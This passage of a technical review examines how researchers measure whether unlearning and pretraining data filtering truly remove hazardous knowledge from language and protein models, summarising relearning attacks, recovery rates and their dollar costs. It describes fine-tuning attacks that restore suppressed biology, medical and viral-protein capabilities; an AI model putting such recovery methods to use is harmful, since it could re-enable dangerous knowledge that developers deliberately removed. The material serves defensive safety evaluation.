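Wen and colleagues are more wary of intermediate checkpoints. They compared optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates, and found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse while the learning rate was falling. Magnusson and colleagues changed only the training text, whereas changing the optimizer changes how a model responds to the learning rate. GRAM and SGTM change which parameters each update affects, so they may behave more like a new optimizer than a new corpus. Ranking them by their finished models is therefore safer.

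Wen and colleagues also show why the magnitude of an effect measured at one model size doesn't apply at another. The best optimizers trained 1.4 times as fast as the standard one at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

A second reference point lets a researcher measure the exponent instead of borrowing it. If baselines trained with compute *C₀* and *C₁* have losses *L₀* and *L₁*, then:

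*b = ln(L₁/L₀) / ln(C₀/C₁)*

The second baseline should be small enough to have a higher loss than the treated model. Suppose again that the treated model's loss is 20% above the first baseline's, that the true exponent is 0.05, and that each reference loss has an error of 1%. If the second baseline has a tenth of the first one's compute, its loss is only 12% higher, so the researcher must extrapolate beyond it to reach the treated model. The estimated 38-fold slowdown is then uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. If the second baseline has a hundredth of the first one's compute, its loss is 26% higher, and the treated model falls between the two. The uncertainty drops to a factor of about 1.2, and the second baseline takes a tenth as much compute to train as in the previous case.

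A filtered model is also a useful second point because it sets the scale's zero, though it doesn't help estimate the exponent.

A power law can always fit two baselines perfectly, so they can't show whether the true curve bends. Checking for a bend takes at least three baselines, and Choshen and colleagues recommend five models as a safe number for predicting losses. *Universal scaling law* (2026) illustrates the accuracy that more data can bring. Its method uses the whole loss curve of every run and assumes that all runs follow the same path from a common starting loss to a final loss that depends on their compute. It doesn't treat a mid-run loss as the final loss of a shorter run. After being fitted to runs with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, the method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. With *b* = 0.05, a 0.5% error would change a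 slowdown by only about 10%.

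## Relearning tests of unlearned and localized models

All of these conversions start from the treated model's current loss, which may fall quickly with further training. A relearning test measures how quickly it falls, and the result is called the relearning cost. Researchers fine-tune the treated model on forget-domain text, checking its loss on other text from the same domain at regular intervals, until that loss matches the baseline's. The test needs no reference curve because the target is the baseline's loss.

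### The origins of the test

Researchers first studied unlearning mainly as a way to remove private or copyrighted data, and some measured how long a model took to relearn that data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) lists Golatkar et al. (2020) and Tarun et al. (2023) as examples. If a model regains its accuracy after a few training steps, the unlearning probably didn't remove much.

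Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a language model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its text completions scored 77% lower than the original model's on a measure of familiarity with the books. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 800 sentences from the books, about 1% of the series, and on 8,000 sentences, about 10%. After fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model scored close to the original model before fine-tuning, but below the fine-tuned original. Whether it recovered therefore depends on which version of the original is the target. Some of the improvement may also have been new learning, because a tenth of the series contains a lot of names and plot.

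Deeb and Roger raise a general problem with relearning tests. If a model recovers after, say, 500 fine-tuning steps, the step count alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. Slow recovery is also ambiguous, because some methods are designed to make fine-tuning harder and may leave the knowledge in place.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger randomly split the facts that a model should forget into two sets, *T* and *V*. The developer unlearns both sets. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on *T*, and the evaluators test it only on *V*. The facts must be independent, so that nobody could infer one in *V* from those in *T*, just as the date of a treaty doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated earthquake. If the model then answers questions about *V* correctly, the information must still have been in its parameters after unlearning.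 Fine-tuning on *T* can make that information accessible again because the unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, so reversing the suppression for one tends to reverse it for the other.

They define complete removal using mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *Y* be the year in which the World Health Organization began, *θ* the original parameters and *U* the unlearning method. Removal is complete if:

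*I(U(θ), Y) = 0*

In other words, if the organization had started in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned parameters would be the same apart from random variation in training. High accuracy on *V* shows that the information is still there. If accuracy is near chance, it probably isn't.

In their main experiments, Deeb and Roger unlearned facts from Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The questions covered dates of 20th-century events, general exam subjects and hazardous knowledge. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retain text, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's retain accuracy by no more than 5%.

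The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so even random guessing would count as partial recovery. If the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions, 88% recovery is a score of 57%. Guessing would score 25%, or 38% recovery. In this example, the attack has restored about 80% of the original model's margin over chance.

Deeb and Roger also taught a model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning to them. Their results suggest that tests on recently taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

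This design works for isolated facts but not for loss on whole articles, because reading one biology article makes the next one easier to predict, even for a model with no hidden knowledge. Tests based on loss need a filtered model, fine-tuned in the same way, as their control. The filtered model has little or nothing to recover, so the amount of text it needs shows how much it takes to learn the domain for the first time.

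### Relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues ran this comparison on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models. They fine-tuned all the parameters on an equal mix of biology and other text, with about 260,000 biology tokens per step, until the biology loss matched the baseline's.

| Method | Steps to match the baseline | Biology tokens | Share of the baseline's biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
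| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 7% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 45% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 49% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 49% |

The last column compares these amounts with the roughly 190 million biology tokens that the baseline processed in pretraining. The strictly filtered model needed about half as many biology tokens, presumably because it already knew English and many other subjects. Counting both halves of the mixture, 350 steps used less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining. Filtering and SGTM therefore resisted fine-tuning much better than RMU, but restoring the knowledge still took far fewer tokens than training a new model.

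SGTM took seven times as many tokens to relearn as RMU, but this ratio is imprecise. The step counts are all multiples of 25, which suggests that Shilov and colleagues compared the losses every 25 steps. If so, RMU caught up between steps 25 and 50, and the true ratio is between 6.5 and 14. The two filters differ by only one 25-step interval.

Before fine-tuning, SGTM's compute penalty on biology was four or five times as large as the filters', but the amounts of fine-tuning the three models needed to relearn biology differ by less than 10%. SGTM started with a higher loss than the strict filter but lost that advantage after the first 150 steps.

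SGTM was also slightly worse than the filtered models at general knowledge, which might have slowed its relearning for reasons unrelated to biology. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general loss was slightly higher than SGTM's (step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one). SGTM took about as many steps to reach the target as the undertrained weak-filter model, and stayed ahead of the strict-filter one for about the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore can't explain most of SGTM's resistance to relearning. But its biology loss fell faster at first than the weak-filter model's, which Shilov and colleagues take as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

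### How a high loss can disappear so quickly

RMU changes very little of the network. Shilov and colleagues ran it for 250 steps with a batch size of four, updating only the neuron layers in three of the model's 16 blocks. It pushes the activations for all biology text towards one random direction, so the later blocks receive useless input but keep whatever they had learned about biology. Fine-tuning probably only has to correct this displacement, which takes much less text than teaching thousands of facts separately. This would also explain why retraining on *T* brings back *V*.

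An exposure equivalent can't detect stored knowledge of this kind. If an RMU model's biology loss is above the zero-exposure loss, a researcher might record its exposure equivalent as zero, the same as a perfectly filtered model's. Yet the RMU model might relearn biology with a seventh of the text the filtered model would need.

### A fixed amount of fine-tuning text

Roland and colleagues fix the amount of text and measure how much of the capability comes back, rather than counting the tokens needed to reach a target. In their experiments on realistic data, they fine-tune each treated model on 512 sequences from each forget domain, or about half a million tokens. They allow up to 200 passes over this text and convert the model's best loss on held-out text into a compute ratio.

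Among the 800-million-parameter models, this fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, which had the lowest forget ratio beforehand. The filtered, LoRA and GRAM models were much more resistant to the fine-tuning.

In a smaller version of the test on the children's stories, they fine-tuned for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each forgotten topic:

| Method | Forget ratio before fine-tuning | Forget ratio after fine-tuning | Increase |
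|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

The filtered models had never trained on these topics, so their increase of 0.09 shows how much a model can learn from the fine-tuning text alone. If 0.87 is the zero point and 1 is full recovery, MaxEnt's final ratio is about 87% of the way up the scale. But its error of ±0.05 is large compared with the scale, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 100%.

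GRAM's resistance to relearning depends on how strictly it confines what it learns. Roland and colleagues varied the share of special-topic updates that also changed the shared core of the network. When none did, the forget ratio was 0.69 before fine-tuning and 0.78 after. When all of them did, it was 0.89 before and 0.97 after, about as high as MaxEnt's. The increase was nearly the same in both cases, so GRAM's ratio before fine-tuning was a fair guide to its ratio afterwards. MaxEnt's ratio before fine-tuning was a poor guide, especially in the 800-million-parameter models.

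### Recovery on questions about hazardous biology

Accuracy can be just as misleading as loss. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) compared several unlearning methods on the biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The paper's own method, LOCUS, swaps activations between matched harmful and harmless prompts to find the parts of a network that matter most for hazardous answers. It then edits a small share of the parameters in those parts, in a way meant to avoid damaging other abilities.

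They fine-tuned small adapters for each unlearned model on 100 examples and measured its accuracy along the way:

| Model and method | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 64.8% | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, LOCUS | 64.8% | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, gradient ascent | 60.9% | 38.6% | 57.8% | 60.8% |
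| Gemma-3-4B, LOCUS | 60.9% | 39.0% | 44.2% | 55.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, gradient ascent | 58.6% | 40.5% | 55.4% | 58.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, LOCUS | 58.6% | 39.8% | 43.9% | 53.8% |

The two Qwen3-8B models were about one point apart after unlearning and 16.5 points apart after 25 steps of fine-tuning. Those 25 steps reversed about 85% of the effect of gradient ascent and 25% of the effect of LOCUS. In all three models, 100 steps reversed about three-quarters of the effect of LOCUS. Das and Roy conclude that their method delays recovery but doesn't prevent it.

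A hundred examples can teach a model only a limited number of new facts, so most of the rise is probably recovered knowledge. Without a filtered model for comparison, it is harder to tell how much of LOCUS's slower recovery reflects real removal.

Das and Roy also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answers from a model's activations. In the layers that LOCUS had edited in Qwen3-8B, the probes scored about 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They scored over 76% in the late layers of the original model. The edited model's own accuracy still returned to 58.4%, even though the probe results suggested that the knowledge had been removed. Deeb and Roger similarly note that probes do badly on RMU models even though jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, can still extract the information.

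### Slow relearning in a damaged model

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026, first appeared 2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues relearn with no more text than the forget set contains. They call forgetting reversible if this nearly restores the original performance on the forget set. In one experiment, they applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, with a penalty that kept its predictions on retain text close to the original model's. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and one training pass over the forget set brought it back to about 77%.

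Reteaching could explain some of that recovery, since the model trained on the same text it was supposed to have forgotten. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried text from a related domain and unrelated text, which both improved performance more slowly than the forget set did. Unrelated text can't have taught the forgotten material again, so any recovery it causes is stronger evidence of suppression.

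Heavier unlearning, such as a long series of removal requests, sometimes caused forgetting that relearning couldn't reverse. But the model's other abilities had usually collapsed too, and Xu and colleagues report only one apparent case of lasting forgetting without this damage. Slow relearning is therefore encouraging only if the model's retain loss is still close to the baseline's. The SGTM experiment uses undertrained filtered models to address a milder form of the same problem.

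### Fixed targets and fixed budgets

The number of tokens or steps needed to reach a fixed target can be very sensitive to the exact target. After 100 steps, the gradient-ascent version of Qwen3-8B was only 0.3 points below its original accuracy, which is less than the variation between runs. Counting steps to the original 64.8% would give "more than 100" for both gradient ascent and LOCUS, and hide the difference between them. With a target of 55%, linear interpolation between the measurements gives about 15 steps for gradient ascent and 76 for LOCUS. LOCUS also takes about five times as many steps with targets of 50% and 58%.

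A fixed fine-tuning budget gives every model a score, even one that never catches up with the baseline, but the gap between models depends on the size of the budget. The gap between the two Qwen3-8B models was 16.5 points after 25 steps and 6.1 points after 100. If researchers measure performance throughout fine-tuning, they can use the same run to report the score at a fixed budget and, for a model that catches up, how much fine-tuning it needed.

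A relearning budget may limit text, computation or both. Roland and colleagues limit the text to half a million tokens per domain, but a model could make up to 200 passes over it and process about 100 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues count the biology tokens processed, so their figure of 13 million is not comparable with the half a million in the other study.

A fixed budget of text also becomes a weaker test as models grow. Half a million tokens is about 22% of the training text in each forget domain for Roland and colleagues' 50-million-parameter models, but about 0.2% for their 5-billion-parameter models. They found that fine-tuning restored less of the capability in larger models, and note that this is expected when the budget is a shrinking share of the training data. The trend is more relevant to an attacker with one small collection of documents than to one who can gather more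 text for a larger model. Roland and colleagues describe their budget as a model of a limited adversary, and expect that substantially more text or computation would partly restore the capability even in filtered models.

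## Relearning tests of filtered and suppressed models

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the model on such text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), restoring the model's performance on dual-use questions took up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Other researchers have since undone document filtering in two or three steps, with about 0.1 million tokens. One filter is unlikely to be 3,000 times as strong as the other, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests.

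### Removing medicine from small models

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical research articles from PubMed until their loss on other PubMed articles matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this loss fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

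Undoing token removal took almost nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. Before fine-tuning, the gap between the two methods looked much larger, with a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar test on models with up to 1.03 billion parameters and added a method of their own, suppression during pretraining. They first filter out the most medical documents, which contain 20% of the corpus's tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the rest, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The extra steps add about 2% to the training compute. This table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss:

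| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU does better than document filtering here because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered. The advantage of token filtering over document filtering is about twofold at the largest size, much smaller than in Rathi and Radford's experiment. The two studies used different optimizers, filtering thresholds and model sizes, any of which might explain the difference.

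The counts for filtering are also coarse. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is between two and three steps on average. Undoing suppression took about 51 steps, or 17 to 26 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi report a ratio of about 20, averaged over three fine-tuning runs, but they pretrained each model only once.

### Why two or three steps can be enough

The counts are low mainly because the filtered model's PubMed loss was already close to the unfiltered model's, only 0.21 nats higher at 1.03 billion parameters. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it wasn't especially good at research articles either. A few steps of fine-tuning on PubMed probably teach a filtered model the layout and common phrases of research articles, and this alone may lower the loss enough to close the gap.

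The models' answers to medical questions support this explanation. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers, both before fine-tuning and at the point where its PubMed loss first matched the unfiltered model's. These are the results at 521 million parameters, in nats above the unfiltered model:

| Method | Loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Loss on medical answers when PubMed loss matches |
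|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The document-filtered model caught up on PubMed almost at once, but its answers were slightly worse than before. *Deep Ignorance* judges attacks by performance on questions, and by that standard this one would have achieved nothing yet. The amount of training needed for relearning therefore depends on which measure has to recover.

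The choice of text also matters. General medicine overlaps heavily with the biology that the filtered models kept, so the models have already learned much of its vocabulary. Specialized facts about biological threats are rarer, and a model can learn one only from text that contains or implies it.

The number of tokens needed also depends on the strength of the attack. Glarou and Jaggi searched over learning rates and warm-up schedules separately for each model and kept the fastest combination, so their counts should be close to the minimum for this kind of attack. The next lower and next higher learning rates both took longer or never reached the target. An attacker who used a single low learning rate would need more tokens.

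Finally, the model in *Deep Ignorance* was almost seven times as large as the largest of these. An unfiltered model of that size has learned more about the forget domain, so the filtered model has to reach a higher score to match it. But size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering barely changed between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters.

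### Relearning more slowly than a model that never saw the data

The suppressed model needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up as the filtered model, although both were pretrained on the same filtered corpus. The filter caught 99% of medical documents in a test, so the filtered model is close to one that never saw the forget domain. If the number of tokens needed to relearn depended only on the knowledge a model had missed, the two models should have needed similar amounts. By this measure, the missing documents account for about 5% of the suppressed model's relearning tokens, and the suppression steps account for the other 95%.

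Some of the 95% might still be lost knowledge. Gradient ascent could have erased medical facts the model picked up from stray sentences, or damaged general features it needs to learn medicine. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest models to 16 million tokens, well past the point where the models' PubMed losses matched. The suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered one, and about as good as the token-filtered one. The effect therefore lasts beyond the first steps of the attack. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the suppressed model knows less or organizes its knowledge differently.

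Another of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments shows that the initial loss is a poor guide to how hard a model is to restore. An optimizer uses running averages of past gradients to set each update. Glarou and Jaggi normally keep separate averages for pretraining and suppression, but they also tried sharing one set. In a 224-million-parameter model, sharing raised the PubMed loss to 25.2 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 8.1 nats for separate averages. But the model with shared averages was easier to restore, taking 2.5 times as many tokens as a filtered model, compared with 3.4 times for the model with separate averages. Most of the extra loss from sharing disappeared within a few steps.

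Starting late makes filtering less effective, because the model has already learned some of the forget domain. But suppression made relearning slower when it started 60% of the way through pretraining than when it started at the beginning. At 521 million parameters, with the same number of suppression steps, relearning took 16 times as long as it did after filtering for the late start, and 13.5 times as long for the early start. This also suggests that the state suppression leaves the model in matters more than how early suppression begins to interfere with learning.

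### Stored knowledge and suppression in an artificial grammar

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar so that they could check exactly what a model still knows, which isn't possible with a subject as large and vague as medicine. Each sequence of 16 tokens comes from a hidden tree with four levels of rules. At every level, a symbol can expand into any of six pairs of symbols at the level below, much as a meaning can have several wordings. After pretraining the networks on the whole grammar, they fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six options.

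The share of deleted options in the networks' output soon fell from a half to nearly zero. However, a linear probe could still identify the symbol behind a deleted pair almost perfectly from a network's activations. The probe's accuracy fell only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues explain the delay by comparing two kinds of parameter change. Their optimizer, Adam, makes updates of roughly the size of the learning rate *η*. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a parameter moves a distance proportional to *η·t* in *t* steps. If they point in random directions, it moves only about *η·√t*. Moving a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/*η* in the first case and 1/*η²* in the second. When the researchers varied the learning rate, the time taken to suppress the output scaled as 1/*η*, and the time to lose the representations scaled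 as 1/*η²*. This suggests that updates in a consistent direction suppress the output, while accumulated noise gradually destroys the stored knowledge.

They then trained the networks on the whole grammar again, starting from various points in the fine-tuning. For each level, they counted the steps until deleted options made up 45% of the output (the normal share is 50%), and compared this count with that of a randomly initialized network.

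For the three higher levels, networks that had stopped using the deleted options but still recognized them relearned them faster than a new network learned them. The same happens after post-hoc unlearning, where stored knowledge speeds up recovery. At the lowest level, the fine-tuned networks took longer than a new network at every starting point, because they had to undo the suppression first and a new network learns these simple rules in very few steps. After the longest fine-tuning, only the top level was still quicker to relearn than to learn from scratch.

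Relearning also began to slow while the probe could still recover the hidden symbols almost perfectly. During this period, fine-tuning made the deleted options less and less probable without removing the network's information about them. A longer relearning time therefore does not prove that more information has been removed. The comparison with new networks used only one random seed, so the exact times are uncertain.

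In a second experiment, which used real languages, Luo and colleagues pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on English and French, fine-tuned it on English alone, and then reintroduced French. The model almost stopped writing French long before its internal representations began to deteriorate, at around step 100 of fine-tuning. If they reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered immediately. After that, it relearned much more slowly, although French had been nearly absent from its output in both cases.

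The amount of training needed for relearning depends on at least two factors. Stored knowledge reduces it, and active suppression increases it, so a model with a lot of both could need as much training as a model with neither.

### Models that fall off the exposure scale

A suppressed model has no exposure equivalent, because its loss is above the zero-exposure loss. At 521 million parameters, the suppressed model's PubMed loss was 11.1 nats above the unfiltered model's. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5 nats. The suppressed model was therefore worse than guessing, unless the unfiltered model's loss was below 0.4, which is implausible at this size. It had learned to give the correct medical tokens extremely low probabilities.

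Extending the exposure scale below zero wouldn't help, because nobody can train a reference model on a negative number of tokens. Researchers also can't subtract the number of fine-tuning tokens the filtered model needs to relearn from the number the suppressed model needs and treat the result as a negative exposure, because the scale is in pretraining tokens.

Dividing the relearning run into two parts would be more informative. The first part ends when the suppressed model's loss has fallen to the filtered model's starting loss, and the second ends when it reaches the unfiltered model's loss. The tokens used in the first part mostly measure how much training it takes to undo suppression. The tokens used in the second part can be compared with the total the filtered model needs to relearn. This division is still imperfect, because models with equal losses may have different knowledge, as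 the losses on medical answers showed.

### Recovery in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues studied filtering in protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models treat each amino acid as a token and learn to fill in hidden tokens. They help predict the effects of mutations, and developers often publish their parameters. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using viral protein sequences as the forget domain. Their broadest filter removed all viral protein sequences and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the sequences.

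Filtering hardly affected the loss on non-viral proteins, which stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's. The loss on viral proteins rose, and rose more in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They report the cost in exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Their settings imply the following token counts for recovering the loss on one large group of viral proteins:

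| Parameters | Compute (exaFLOPs) | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Less than 0.04 | Less than 131 million | Less than 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | 262 to 393 million | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 918 million to 1.05 billion | 0.29% to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 786 million to 1.31 billion | 0.25% to 0.42% |

The ranges reflect how often the researchers measured the loss, which was every 500 steps for most models but only four times in 5,000 steps for the largest.

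These token counts are thousands of times higher than those for PubMed, even though some of the models are smaller. One reason is that the unfiltered protein models had trained many times on the viral sequences themselves, while the unfiltered medical models had little or no special training on the kind of article used in the test. Viral proteins made up about 0.9% of the protein training sequences, so if their lengths were typical, each unfiltered protein model had processed roughly 2.8 billion viral tokens. The 650-million-parameter model recovered after about a third of that.

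The amount of retraining needed for recovery again depends on how recovery is measured. At 3 billion parameters, the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins recovered after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, less than half the compute needed for the loss to recover. In the medical experiment, the loss recovered long before the ability to answer questions. A loss threshold can therefore overstate or understate the retraining needed to restore a useful ability.

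By the time the 650-million-parameter models had caught up on viral proteins, fine-tuning had also raised their loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. This increase was larger than the change from filtering, but small compared with the gap on viral proteins that fine-tuning had closed.

### A share of pretraining that falls or rises with scale

Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to relearn medicine. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models need a larger share of their pretraining tokens, which they present as contrary to the earlier result. The findings may be compatible because the studies chose the amount of pretraining differently.

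Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. A token takes about as much compute in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so a model with *N* parameters that relearns from *T* tokens uses a share *T/(20·N)* of its pretraining compute. For the same *T*, a model ten times as large uses a tenth of that share. Glarou and Jaggi also used about 20 tokens per parameter. Between their smallest and largest filtered models, the number of fine-tuning tokens fell by about a quarter, but the share fell roughly twelvefold, from 0.006% to 0.0005%. For the suppressed models, the number of tokens rose fivefold, but the share still fell, from 0.017% to 0.010%.

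Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion pretraining tokens, so their share rises whenever *T* does. Dividing their token counts by 20 tokens per parameter instead would reverse the trend, giving 9% to 13% at 150 million parameters, 7% to 8% at 650 million, and about 1% to 2% at 3 billion. This changes only the denominator, and models with less pretraining would need a different amount of data to relearn. But it shows that a rising or falling share means little unless the amount of pretraining is also known.

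The rise in *T* itself is clear only up to 650 million parameters. The range for the 3-billion-parameter model includes the whole range for the 650-million-parameter one, so the larger model may have needed either more or fewer tokens. It definitely used more compute in total, because it uses about four times as much per token.

### Relearning costs in money

Maiwald and colleagues also convert their results into dollars:

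*cost = price per hour × operations / (utilization × peak operations per hour)*

They assume an H100 graphics processor that rents for $4 an hour and achieves 34% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, an exaFLOP costs about $3.30. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's loss on viral proteins would cost between $47 and $79, and restoring its mutation predictions would cost about $16 to $23. Pretraining the same model would cost about $19,000.

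Money makes it possible to compare attacks on models of different sizes. This table applies the same price to the language models, using six operations per parameter per token:

| Filtered model | Fine-tuning tokens | Compute (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical filtering, 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million | 0.0006 | 0.2 cents |
| Medical filtering with suppression, 1.03 billion parameters | 2.09 million | 0.013 | 4 cents |
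| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million | Up to 12.6 | Up to $42 |
| Protein filtering, 3 billion parameters | 0.79 to 1.31 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

For *Deep Ignorance*, Maiwald and colleagues used the reported running time instead and estimated about $50 per attack, which is close to the figure here. The table also shows that the twentyfold benefit of suppression, though large as a comparison between methods, adds less than four cents to the price of an attack on these small models. It is unknown whether the ratio would hold in a model expensive enough for it to matter.

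Dollar figures go out of date quickly. If the hourly price halved, every cost in the table would halve too, even though retraining the models would take as many operations as before. Better software would also lower the costs. At 43% utilization, which developers have achieved in large training runs, the protein model would cost $37 to $62. Papers should therefore give the number of operations alongside the price, as Maiwald and colleagues do.

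The figures also cover only a successful run. An attacker may have to try several learning rates, though even 20 attempts on the suppressed medical model would cost less than a dollar. Skilled labour or data could easily cost more than the computation. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences. They consider this reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant data is public, but note that it may not be reasonable for other subjects. Their estimate for *Deep Ignorance* also assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

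Limits on access to data might therefore be a stronger barrier than the cost of computation. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families, and data on the others did little to make up for it. An attacker without data on the missing families would have trouble restoring the model's performance on them, however much they spent on computation. But the barrier is incomplete, because fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations on one benchmark and 33% on another. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning remained ahead.

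When the text is scarce, the number of distinct tokens is more relevant than the number processed. The attack on the protein models used about 435,000 sequences of at most 1,024 tokens each, or no more than 445 million tokens in total, so the 650-million-parameter model was probably trained on the data more than twice over before it recovered. A report that gives a relearning cost in dollars should also state the amount of distinct text and whether that text is public.

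## What loss and accuracy show that an equivalent hides

Converting a loss into tokens or compute makes sense only if models with the same forget loss are about equally capable. Glarou and Jaggi's results cast some doubt on that assumption. At 1.03 billion parameters, their suppressed model's PubMed loss was 8.04 nats above the unfiltered model's, while their RMU model's was only 4.05 nats above. But on the correct answers to medical questions, the RMU model had the higher loss, 4.69 nats above the unfiltered model's compared with 4.09 for the suppressed model. Both models are off the exposure scale, but the disagreement between the two measures suggests that models with equal PubMed losses could differ a lot in how well they answer questions.

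The results for the protein models are similar. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering significantly raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, but significantly worsened predictions of mutation effects only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They also used the models' internal representations to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch once it folds. Filtering clearly worsened these predictions from 150 million parameters upwards, though it lowered precision by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. The higher loss at 150 million parameters therefore indicated a reduction in capability that the mutation test couldn't detect.

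### Exam scores near chance

Rathi and Radford measured accuracy as well as loss because loss masking excludes medical tokens from the training loss, so a test that measures loss on those tokens favours the method. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, then tested them on MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, in the style of the US licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance on both. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, but not in subjects further from medicine.

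These results confirm that filtering removed a useful ability, but they give little indication of how much. Document filtering had caused a slowdown of about 30-fold and token removal a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, yet both kinds of model scored near chance on MedMCQA. This is a floor effect. A model that guesses at random still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right, so the test can't separate models with little medical knowledge from models with even less. Researchers also can't convert such a score into an amount of data, because an ordinary model would score about 25% after training on any small amount of medical text.

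A score near chance also leaves room for some knowledge. The MedQA-USMLE test set has 1,273 questions, and a model that guessed every answer would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is:

*25% + 75%·k*

On a four-choice test, a model that knew the answers to 3% of the questions, or about 40, and guessed the rest would score about 27%, so it would be hard to tell from a model that knew none. Those 40 answers would hardly matter if the subject were medicine, but they might if it were building a weapon.

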